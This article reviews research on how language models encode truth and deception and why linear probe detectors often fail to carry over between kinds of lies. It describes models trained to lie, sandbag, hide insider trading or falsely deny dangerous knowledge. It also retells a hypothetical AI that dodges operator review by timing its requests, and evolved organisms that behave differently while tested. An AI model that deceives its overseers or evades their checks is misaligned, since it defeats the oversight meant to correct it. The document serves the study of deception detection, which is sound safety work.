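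To study the idea in isolation, the researchers trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A network that works out from the first pair which case it is in can predict the last token better. With many possible attributes, the average saving is

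H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the main experiment, with ρ = 0.99, training had two phases:

1. **Memorization.** Within about 1,000 batches of training data, the network had learned the correct attribute for almost every subject. It predicted that attribute confidently even after a false first pair.
2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true from false sequences. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorized attribute when the first pair was false.

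Higher values of ρ delayed the second phase, but it still occurred at 0.999. It did not occur when every training sequence was true.

The network computes whether a statement is true by adding a vector derived from the subject to one derived from the stated attribute. The two largely cancel if the statement is true and leave a remainder if it is false. This matters for the linearity claim because truth first appears as a difference in the magnitude of the sum.

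Suppose that a true statement gives the vector (1, 0, 0), one false statement gives (1, 1, −1) and another gives (1, −1, 1). No linear probe can separate the true statement from the false ones, because its vector lies halfway between theirs. Normalization divides each vector by its length. The first entry stays at 1 for the true statement but falls to about 0.58 for the false ones, so a threshold on that entry can now separate them. Linear probes on the trained networks also did no better than guessing before normalization and succeeded after it.

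The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained small transformers on simple factual sentences. They also tested a prediction of the theory in Llama 3 8B, which was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one possible way for a linear truth code to form and do not expect large models to use exactly the same one.

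Unlike the softmax derivation, this account applies to truth even though truth is not a property of the next word and a network can compute it before the last layer. However, "truth" here means that the text a model reads agrees with what the model has memorized, so an honest mistake by the writer would count as false and a misleading but literally true statement would count as true. The theory could extend to characters who lie, because knowing that someone is lying helps to predict what they will say next. It gives no comparable reason for a model to track its own deception, particularly if the model learned to deceive in later training that rewards success at a task rather than at predicting text.

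The account also does not rule out that limited space could lead a network to store truth nonlinearly. A linear truth code appeared across the tested network widths and numbers of facts, except in networks with only 32 dimensions. Those networks may have failed to track truth, or they may have stored it in another form.

### Whether having two values is enough

A defender of the restricted claim can combine these accounts into a reasonable argument. Weekdays form a circle because they repeat in a cycle of seven, whereas deception has two values, since a speaker is either deceiving someone or not. The symmetry theory predicts a single direction for a concept with two values. Korchinski and colleagues explain why that direction could stay the same across topics, and Ravfogel and colleagues explain why training could produce something like it. This argument does not depend on which features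 researchers have found to be nonlinear, so the defender is not simply excluding the counterexamples after the fact. It also predicts that concepts with two values will not have nonlinear codes, and that prediction could turn out to be false.

The onion code contradicts that prediction. In the smallest version, h = s₁ + 0.1s₂, the second token is always +1 or −1, yet no threshold on h can recover it. The number of values a concept takes explains why weekdays form a circle, but it doesn't explain the onion code, which comes from limited space and the order in which the network reads its memory. To rule out onion codes, a defender of the prediction has to add that language models have enough room for a linear code or read their memory differently. That claim is about the network, so it would apply to any concept, not only deception.

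A concept with two values can also lack a direction because it combines two other concepts. In Korchinski and colleagues' formula, a word's vector has a term for each attribute but none for combinations of attributes. For example, the property "either royal or female, but not both" is true of "king" and "woman" and false of "queen" and "man". The vectors for "king" and "woman" then have the same average as those for "queen" and "man", so no linear probe can separate the two pairs.

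Lee and colleagues describe a real example of this pattern in a network trained on records of games of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes could tell black from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A piece's color depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is. Only one of the two distinctions was easy for a linear probe to read, even though both have two values.

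Deception may be a combination of this kind, since a lie is a mismatch between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes. A network can still give a combination its own direction if it computes the result and stores it. Ravfogel's networks did this for the comparison between a stated attribute and the memorized one, because the result improved their predictions. Whether a combination gets its own direction therefore depends on whether training favors computing it, which can't be determined by counting the concept's values.

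Braun's results also suggest that two-valued concepts differ in how well a single direction fits them. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about behavior and personality, where each question had two possible answers, by adding each set's average difference between the activations for the two answers. Steering was less reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in different directions or when the two groups of activations overlapped along their average difference. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture a behavior. A probe might still detect some of the behaviors that Braun could not steer reliably.

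A model that deceives someone may well benefit from keeping track of what it is hiding, which could lead it to represent its own deception. But any representation that the model's later layers can use, including a nonlinear one, would provide the same benefit.

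## Which concepts are relevant to deception, and how they combine

The restricted claim is that models represent deception-relevant concepts linearly, so testing it requires a list of those concepts. Philosophers' definitions of lying suggest at least four: what the speaker asserts, what the speaker believes, what the audience will come to believe, and what the speaker intends. Even if a model has a direction for each concept, it may not have one for their combination. The list also has no obvious end, because a lie can be about anything.

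### What makes a statement a lie

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The most widely accepted definition requires the speaker to make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

A lie need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but by chance the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, although his statement was true and deceived nobody about where the comrade was.

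Deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success but doesn't require a statement. For example, a homeowner can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. When deception does involve a statement, the statement can be truthful. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and Mary answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

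| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker want the audience to believe something the speaker thinks is false? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary lie | Usually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that happens to be true | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palter | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading omission | No statement | No statement | Yes | No |
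| Obvious exaggeration | Yes | No | No | No |

Philosophers dispute some of these entries. A few count every intentionally deceptive statement as a lie, including palters. Others think a speaker can lie without trying to deceive, as when a guilty witness denies everything while knowing nobody will believe it. Philosophers also disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception, since it creates no false belief.

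A detector's mistakes depend on which column it tracks. A probe that responds to false statements would flag honest errors and miss palters. A probe that responds when the speaker disbelieves the statement would catch every lie in the table, but it would also flag exaggeration and miss palters and omissions. Only the fourth column covers every attempt to deceive.

Developers worry most about a narrower category, strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. The paper distinguishes this from simpler kinds of deception using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, regardless of what its owner believes. A poker player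 bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

These behaviors can look identical from outside, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behavior changes too. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that these behaviors share much inside a model, and they expect the simpler kinds to rely on separate, specialized mechanisms. If so, "deception" refers to several internal states, and a direction that represents one of them might not represent the others.

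### Why a mismatch needs its own coordinate

The simplest lie involves only an assertion and a belief. Let s be +1 if a model asserts a statement and −1 if it denies it. Let b be +1 if the model believes the statement and −1 if it disbelieves it. If we ignore intention, the model is honest when s and b are equal and lies when they differ. Logicians call this combination an XOR, short for "exclusive or".

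| Assertion s | Belief b | Case | Probe score s − b − 1 | Product sb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Honest yes | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | Honest no | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | False yes | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | False no | −3 | −1 |

Suppose the activation represents s and b linearly, as two separate coordinates. The honest cases and the lies then have the same average, (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, just as none could separate "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man" in the earlier example. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. The probe in the table detects the false yes but misses the false no.

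If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe on these two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (counting ties as half), which is no better than guessing, even if its accuracy is 75%. This failure won't show up if all the lies in the test set happen to be false yeses, because the same probe then ranks every lie above every honest answer and gets an AUROC of 1.0.

The problem also arises when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a model asserts one of the seven days and believes one of the seven, and its activation is the sum of a vector for the asserted day and a vector for the believed day. Of the 49 combinations, 7 match and 42 don't. Within each group, every day is asserted equally often and believed equally often, so the two groups again have the same average activation and no linear probe can separate them. This holds whether the days lie on a circle or each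 have their own direction. Additive structure helps a probe for a single feature work in new situations, but here it prevents a linear probe from detecting the mismatch until the model computes it.

The computation is easy. If the model writes the product sb as a third coordinate, the plane where that coordinate is zero separates the lies from the honest answers. Two ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can also separate them. One receives s − b as input and the other b − s, and their outputs add up to 2 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer.

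The other conditions for lying are easier to add. If m is 1 when there is a mismatch and i is 1 when the speaker intends the audience to believe the statement, then m + i exceeds 1.5 only when both hold. An obvious exaggeration has m = 1 and i = 0, so it stays below the threshold. But a probe for all attempts to deceive needs a second comparison, between what the speaker believes and what they want the audience to believe.

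### Whether models compute combinations they don't seem to need

Experiments are needed to determine whether real models write such a third coordinate. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested a more general hypothesis, that a language model that represents two features linearly also represents their XOR linearly, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to disprove it.

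The test used true and false statements about which countries cities are in, half of them containing "not". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. A linear probe could identify the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, although there is no obvious reason for a model to track it. Marks got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

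When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the individual words, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by getting three of the four cases right. The extra coordinate therefore seems to come from training and not just from the model's thousands of dimensions. Another researcher ran a similar experiment on a different model, using the sentiment of Amazon reviews instead of negation, and reached only 75% on the XOR, so the effect may be less general than the first results suggested.

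If models do compute XORs this freely, a mismatch between assertion and belief might get a direction without any special reason. But the same habit would give probes a new way to fail. Suppose an activation has equally large coordinates for a, b and ab, and a researcher trains a probe for a using only examples in which b is −1. In those examples ab is always equal to −a, so the training data cannot show which coordinate to use, and the probe uses both:

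score = a − ab = a(1 − b)

The score is 2a on the training examples, so the probe classifies them perfectly. On examples where b is +1, the score is always zero, and the probe is useless because b never varied during training. Probes often do work on new kinds of data. If this kind of failure were typical, they almost never would, because every training set keeps a great many features constant.

Most replies to Marks resolve this by supposing that XOR coordinates are weaker than the basic ones, and the data partly support this. Negation and the Alice–Bob distinction appeared in the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A weaker XOR coordinate helps a lot because if the ab coordinate is, for example, a third as large as the a coordinate, a difference-of-averages probe gives a score proportional to a(1 − b/9), which always has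 the same sign as a.

The replies disagree about why weak XORs exist. The XORs may be a by-product of how models compute other things. For example, if the same attention heads carry two features, each feature may come out slightly different when the other is present, and a probe can detect the XOR from that difference if the difference is consistent. One commenter found in a simulation that random networks produced XORs only when their input contained many redundant copies of the features. Models may instead compute many combinations early because it isn't yet clear which ones will be useful. Marks gave most weight to a third explanation, in which a model represents many meaningful features that correlate slightly with the XOR, and the probe adds up their weak signals.

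The explanation matters for a deception detector because the model doesn't use a by-product, so it could disappear when the topic or wording changes, even if the model is still lying.

### Truth in affirmative and negated statements

Negation is a documented case of this kind of failure. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on statements labeled "Alice" worked well on those labeled "Bob", but one trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown in 2023 that earlier lie detectors could fail on negated statements.

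Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the failure to a pair of truth directions. One direction, t_G, separates true from false in every statement. The other, t_P, also separates them, but it switches sides when the statement is negated. If τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, the two directions contribute

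τt_G + τp t_P

to the activation. The second term contains the product of truth and polarity, so it is the kind of XOR coordinate that Marks found.

In an invented example where t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), true affirmative statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). A difference-of-averages probe trained on these affirmative statements has the weights (2, 4). True negated statements lie at (1, −2) and score −6, while false ones lie at (−1, 2) and score +6, so the probe misclassifies every negated statement. If the researcher trains on both kinds, the second coordinate averages out, the weights become (2, 0), and the probe classifies all four cases correctly.

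Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in several models from the Llama and Gemma families. They trained a classifier on simple statements of both kinds, and it separated true from false with 94% accuracy. It classified 95% of cases correctly in more realistic scenarios, where the model generated the lies itself.

Like Ravfogel's small networks, these models therefore compute and linearly store at least one mismatch that matters for lying. This is the mismatch between what a statement says and what the model has learned. But the direction researchers find depends on what the training statements have in common. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of truth and something else, such as whether the text is in French. Bürger and colleagues cannot rule this out, though t_G generalized to new topics, new types of statement and different punctuation.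 Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, describes the number of dimensions as depending on the model's knowledge, at least in small language models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that different kinds of truth have distinct but partly overlapping directions.

### Where the class of relevant concepts ends

Suppose an assistant believes a meeting is on Wednesday but tells the user it is on Thursday. The lie uses the concepts of Wednesday and Thursday, which language models represent as points on a circle. If "deception-relevant" covers every concept a lie might use, it covers the days of the week and every other subject, and the restricted claim becomes as broad as the strong hypothesis it was meant to replace. If the term covers only the final property, "this is a lie", the circle is no longer a counterexample, but the claim then leaves out the beliefs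 and intentions that make something a lie.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* divides strategic deception into the abilities it seems to require: a model of the world, of oneself and of what the user thinks, long-term goals, and a way to hide one's reasoning. The essay presents this division as a research plan, because the simpler abilities may be easier to find inside a neural network than deception as a whole. It suggests that deception need not correspond to a single internal variable, and compares searching for one to asking where the university is after seeing all the colleges and libraries at Oxford.

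A model's representation of what the user thinks is a good test, because beliefs come in degrees. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states and found that the activations encode how likely each hidden state is. With three hidden states, the probabilities must add up to 1, so a belief is a point in a triangle and takes two numbers to describe. A linear map could recover those points from the activations, so the beliefs were multidimensional but still linearly decodable. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this work to structure that large models learn from the prompt.

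Models represent other beliefs as curves. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right average and spread. Its activations for different averages lay along one smooth curve, and those for different spreads along another.

Linear classifiers could identify which of nine averages, from 300 to 700, the model had inferred, with accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate the further along the curve the researchers tested it. Steering in a straight line also failed. When they moved the activation halfway from 300 to 700, the model's predictions centered on about 500 but spread much too widely, so the edit had changed the model's certainty as well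 as its estimate.

These experiments concern a model's own beliefs about numbers or hidden states, not its beliefs about what a user thinks. If models represent a user's beliefs in a similar way, a single probe for "the user now believes something false" might work only for users and topics close to those in the probe's training data.

### Deception built from harmless steps

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI could deceive people without any of its thoughts being about deception. If misleading its operators would help an AI reach its goal, that is a fact about the world. An AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts may exploit this one even if its training has removed every recognizably deceptive thought.

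Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology lab. Training has given the AI a mechanism that shuts down deceptive thoughts.

1. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The cause is that people are reviewing them, but the AI cannot think about avoiding review, because the mechanism stops any such thought.
2. A general routine for getting stuck work moving again translates the problem into an abstract graph. The operators become nodes, and their tendency to check things carefully becomes a set of numbers.
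3. A search through the graph finds a way to avoid the delay: send about a dozen small requests first, then send the long one on a particular weekday.

Each routine is useful for other work, such as planning or strategy games, so training it away would make the AI much less capable. Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect a real AI to reason in exactly this way. He claims that some route of this kind will exist in any sufficiently capable system.

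*thoughts on solving deep deception 1* supports the argument with a real case. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms then evolved that paused their replication during the test and resumed it afterwards, even though they had no thoughts for a detector to find. Ofria solved the problem by measuring replication in the main population, the outcome that mattered.

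By the traditional definition, Ofria's organisms did not deceive anyone, because they had no intentions. It is debatable whether the AI in Soares's story intends its operators to believe anything false. A developer could reasonably say that a deception detector isn't meant for such cases, but would still need some other protection against them.

Defenders of the restricted claim can reasonably reply to the weekday problem that a detector only needs to read the final property. How the model stores s and b doesn't matter as long as it also writes sb. A single coordinate for "this is not what I believe" would work equally well for lies about meetings, cities and chemical formulas.

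In the discussion below *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a commenter similarly proposed that a detector could look for cases where a model believes one thing and says the opposite, arguing that this would include all strategic deception. But it would miss palters. A co-author of the essay gave another exception, the bullshitter, who says whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true. In the earlier notation, such a speaker might have b = 0, so sb would also be 0 and fall exactly on the detector's boundary. The co-author also doubted that every belief is available to read. A model may well store the fact that Paris is in France, but it may not store a judgment about whether a particular safeguard is adequate.

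The reply doesn't answer Soares, because the model in that story never computes the final property. More generally, Smith and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a detector to work beyond its training examples unless some internal mechanism is consistently active whenever the model deceives. Their extreme example is a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might call some of the replies deceptive, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. In 2025, they thought that language models mostly did have a consistent mechanism, because a model could hardly carry out a complicated deception without first reasoning about it in words. A monitor can find that reasoning by reading the text, so it offers little support for a claim about directions in the activations.

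## Evidence on how truth and deception are encoded

A linear probe usually separates true statements from false ones, and lies from honest answers, very well when researchers train and test it on the same kind of material. Nonlinear probes rarely do much better. But a linear probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another, and some probes give lies lower deception scores than honest answers. Whether these failures count against the restricted claim depends on their cause. Deception could lack a direction, or it could have a different direction in each setting.

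### Linear and nonlinear probes for truth

One way to test the restricted claim is to train a linear probe and a more flexible one on the same activations. If the flexible probe scores much higher, the activations hold information that a weighted sum can't extract.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports this comparison for three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The multilayer probe had two hidden layers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models, with each probe at the model layer where it scored highest.

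| Benchmark | Linear probe | Multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions about a given passage) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| Simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the scores of the linear and nonlinear probes differed by at most 0.01. On HaluEval and the simple facts, a nonlinear probe had almost no room to improve on the linear one.

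The TruthfulQA and FEVER results are weaker evidence. Aiersilan used 400 examples per benchmark, with about 280 for training and 80 for testing. The multilayer probe had to fit roughly a million weights to those 280 examples, which is too little data to learn a complicated encoding. Scores also varied more between training runs than between probes. The benchmarks supplied the answers, so the probes measured whether a model represents a given answer as false, not whether the model is lying.

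*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, linear probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 in the smallest GPT-2 and up to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B. No question appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers then used partial least squares to find the directions that vary most closely with correctness, and probes worked best with only two to eight of them.

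Within that small space, nearest-neighbor classifiers, kernel methods and other nonlinear rules came within 0.02 of the linear probe in nine models. A much simpler rule, which checks whether an activation is closer to the average correct answer or the average incorrect one, did equally well. Giving each class two or three averages made detection 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points worse, though it should have helped if false answers formed several separate groups.

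However, this comparison favors linear codes, because the nonlinear classifiers appear to have received only directions that correlate with the label. In an XOR code, the two classes have the same average along every direction, so partial least squares would discard the dimensions that a nonlinear classifier needs.

Cho and colleagues also have some evidence that Qwen2-7B uses the correctness direction when it answers questions. They moved the model's activations along this direction while it answered 617 held-out questions. Its error rate was 61% at one extreme and 52% at the other, while moving the activations along random directions barely changed it.

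### Truth and falsehood as separate directions

A probe with a single score treats falsehood as the opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested that assumption in 16 models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, it included a third class about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model can have learned about.

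Three linear probes were trained for each model, one to separate true statements from all the others, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither. The weights of the first two probes had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, of 1.93 out of a possible 2. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, these weights would point in opposite directions and their effective rank would be 1.

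Adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). A difference-of-averages probe for "true" against the rest has weights (1.5, −0.5), and one for "false" against the rest has weights (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1. Yet the true and false statements lie on one line, and a single linear probe separates them perfectly.

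The finding is therefore evidence against a one-dimensional scale that covers all three classes, but the classes can still be decoded linearly. The study used only linear probes, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave open whether nonlinear ones would do better. They also found that probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence. A deception detector could make the same mistake when a model asserts something it has no belief about.

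Vicidomini compared two ways of choosing a direction for truth, one using the axis along which matched true and false sentences differ most and the other using logistic regression. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, and logistic regression scored 0.989. On a mixture of two very different datasets, they scored 0.638 and 0.841, respectively.

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows the facts less well or the material is more varied. But the logistic probe computes a single weighted sum, so it too reads only one direction. The gap therefore shows that the direction of greatest difference can be a poor one to read, particularly on mixed material, but not that reading truth requires several directions.

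The same study repeated the negation test of Bürger and colleagues. An axis fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. Averaging the affirmative and negated directions raised the score on negated sentences to 0.954. Truth was therefore linearly readable in both kinds of sentence, but fitting to affirmative sentences alone did not produce a direction that worked for both.

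### Deception within and across datasets

Early results for deception looked as good as those for truth. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on factual statements preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

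*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince the user of something false, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on questions where the model was under pressure to lie about facts.

The researchers then changed the instructions used in training, for example by asking for a white lie, a bluff or a forgery. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation between probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The 0.797 is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes by their scores on the test data. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset was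 also the best on the other half only 45% of the time.

Linear probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest of it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some weighted sum of the activations therefore separates each of these nine datasets almost perfectly, so nonlinearity can't explain why the instruction-trained probes scored much lower on them.

But scores like 0.993 don't show that the probes detected deception, because a probe trained within a dataset can use anything that differs between its honest and deceptive examples, including the topic or the wording of the instructions. A probe can also follow something related to deception. In the same study, the original probe flagged a truthful answer that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

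### One training set and four kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues created the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025 to cover a wider range of lies, varying both the model's reason for lying and the subject of the lie. According to Moustafa and colleagues, existing detectors often failed when moved from one type of lie to another, particularly when a reader could not recognize the lie from the transcript alone.

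Moustafa's team used four parts of this benchmark to test whether more expressive probes would solve the problem. In the first, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it. In the other two, the model is asked for help with something harmful, and it either picks a multiple-choice answer it believes is wrong or denies knowing how to do a dangerous task when it does know.

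The researchers trained their probes on 1,000 examples from a different dataset, DolusChat, which contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They compared several designs in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B:

- **Logistic.** This is an ordinary linear probe.
- **Quadratic.** This probe adds products of pairs of activation entries to the weighted sum. It could therefore compute a mismatch between assertion and belief, the product sb in the earlier example.
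- **Truth–polarity.** This probe first reduces the activation to two learned directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is negated.
- **Follow-up.** The researchers add the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in the answer "No", and train a linear probe on the activation at the last token.

They also trained a follow-up probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half to estimate the best a linear probe could do. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from a layer about 20% of the way through the model, and the second from a layer about 66% through.

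| Type of lie | Logistic | Quadratic | Truth–polarity | Follow-up, trained on DolusChat | Follow-up, trained on the same type of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Keeping a gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
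| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The probes trained on DolusChat averaged about the same as guessing, and the quadratic probe did slightly worse than the linear one. Linear probes trained on the same type of lie averaged 0.93 when they read activations from the follow-up question. The follow-up probe trained on DolusChat had the same design and read the same token but averaged 0.41, so the choice of training data made a very large difference. The logistic probe's 0.47 is not directly comparable with the 0.93 because that probe read activations averaged over the model's response.

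The average of 0.47 also obscures a large difference between types of lie. The logistic probe scored 0.84 on one type and 0.13 on another, denied knowledge, where it ranked honest answers above lies in 87% of pairs. Reversing its scores would have detected denied knowledge well, but knowing to do so would have required labeled examples. The information was present along the probe's direction with the opposite sign, a pattern that a nonlinear code would not normally produce.

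Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents denying dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from a direct fabrication. But the probe may have measured something else, such as how much substantive content an answer contains, which might be associated with lying in DolusChat and with honesty in this test. Moustafa and colleagues also list the difference between their artificial training data and the test prompts as a likely contributor to the result. The high score of the probe trained on the same type of lie needs similar caution, because every lie in that set is a denial and the probe may have learned partly to recognize denials.

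At the default threshold, the logistic probe detected at least 91% of the lies in the convincing game but at most 1% of the false denials of dangerous knowledge.

The researchers trained logistic probes on each of three types of lie (fabrications, omissions and exaggerations) and on all three together. Which training set worked best depended on the test set and the layer, but it was never the mixture. However, all three types came from the same artificial dataset, so the mixture may not have been varied enough to force the probe to find a common direction.

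In Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe did slightly better than the logistic probe, averaging 0.54 against 0.49 across ordinary activations and sparse autoencoder features (the two gave similar results). Much of this lead came from false denials of dangerous knowledge, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 on ordinary activations and the logistic probe scored 0.35. But reversing the logistic probe's scores would raise its result from 0.35 to 0.65, so they contained more information about these lies than the quadratic probe's scores did.

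Another result leaves more room for a nonlinear code in Gemma. Linear probes tested on the same type of lie they were trained on averaged 0.77, and scored only 0.61 on wrong multiple-choice answers. Gemma may encode these lies nonlinearly, there may have been too little data, or the follow-up question may have been a poor place to probe. A nonlinear probe trained on the same type of lie would help distinguish these explanations, but the study trained its quadratic probes only on DolusChat.

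### Nonlinear encoding or a changing direction

A small example shows how the two explanations of failure differ. Suppose that honest activations lie at (−1, 0) and deceptive ones at (1, 0) in one setting, while honest activations lie at (0, −1) and deceptive ones at (0, 1) in another. A probe with the weights (1, 0) works perfectly in the first setting but gives every activation in the second a score of zero. Deception is linear in each setting but has a different direction. A probe trained on both could use the weights (1, 1), which give every deceptive activation a score of 1 and every honest one a score of −1.

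Suppose instead that the second setting reverses the first, with honest activations at (1, 0) and deceptive ones at (−1, 0). No single linear probe on these coordinates works in both settings, even with an extra coordinate that identifies the setting, because deception is then an XOR of the setting and the position along the line. Here the two explanations describe the same facts. Deception is linear within each setting but nonlinear across the two combined, so a claim of linearity has to specify the distribution on which it was evaluated.

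These cases lead to different predictions:

| Test | Nonlinear in each setting | Different directions | Reversed direction, no other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained and tested in one setting | Fails | Works | Works |
| Linear probe moved to another setting | Fails | Often fails | Gives reversed scores |
| Linear probe trained on both settings | Fails | Can work | Fails |

In most of the experiments described above, probes scored high when trained and tested on the same type of lie, which rules out the explanation in the first column. Researchers have to train probes on several settings at once to choose between the explanations in the other two.

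Cho and colleagues found that a truth probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other benchmarks. When they trained on several benchmarks and tested on one they had left out, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.81 in Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 in Qwen2-7B. So a single truth direction often works well on benchmarks it was not trained on. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. The cause is unclear, because they were the only models in the comparison with fewer than a billion parameters and the only ones not trained to follow instructions.

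Jayabahu showed that a probe can give reversed scores even when the model's activations contain a direction that works in both settings. In a simple game, the prompt includes a secret bit, in a sentence such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave every rival in the test a false answer.

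A researcher with only honest examples would train a truth probe on conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit and the model's prescribed answer are identical, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe should track. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer gives reversed scores for the truth, and its AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

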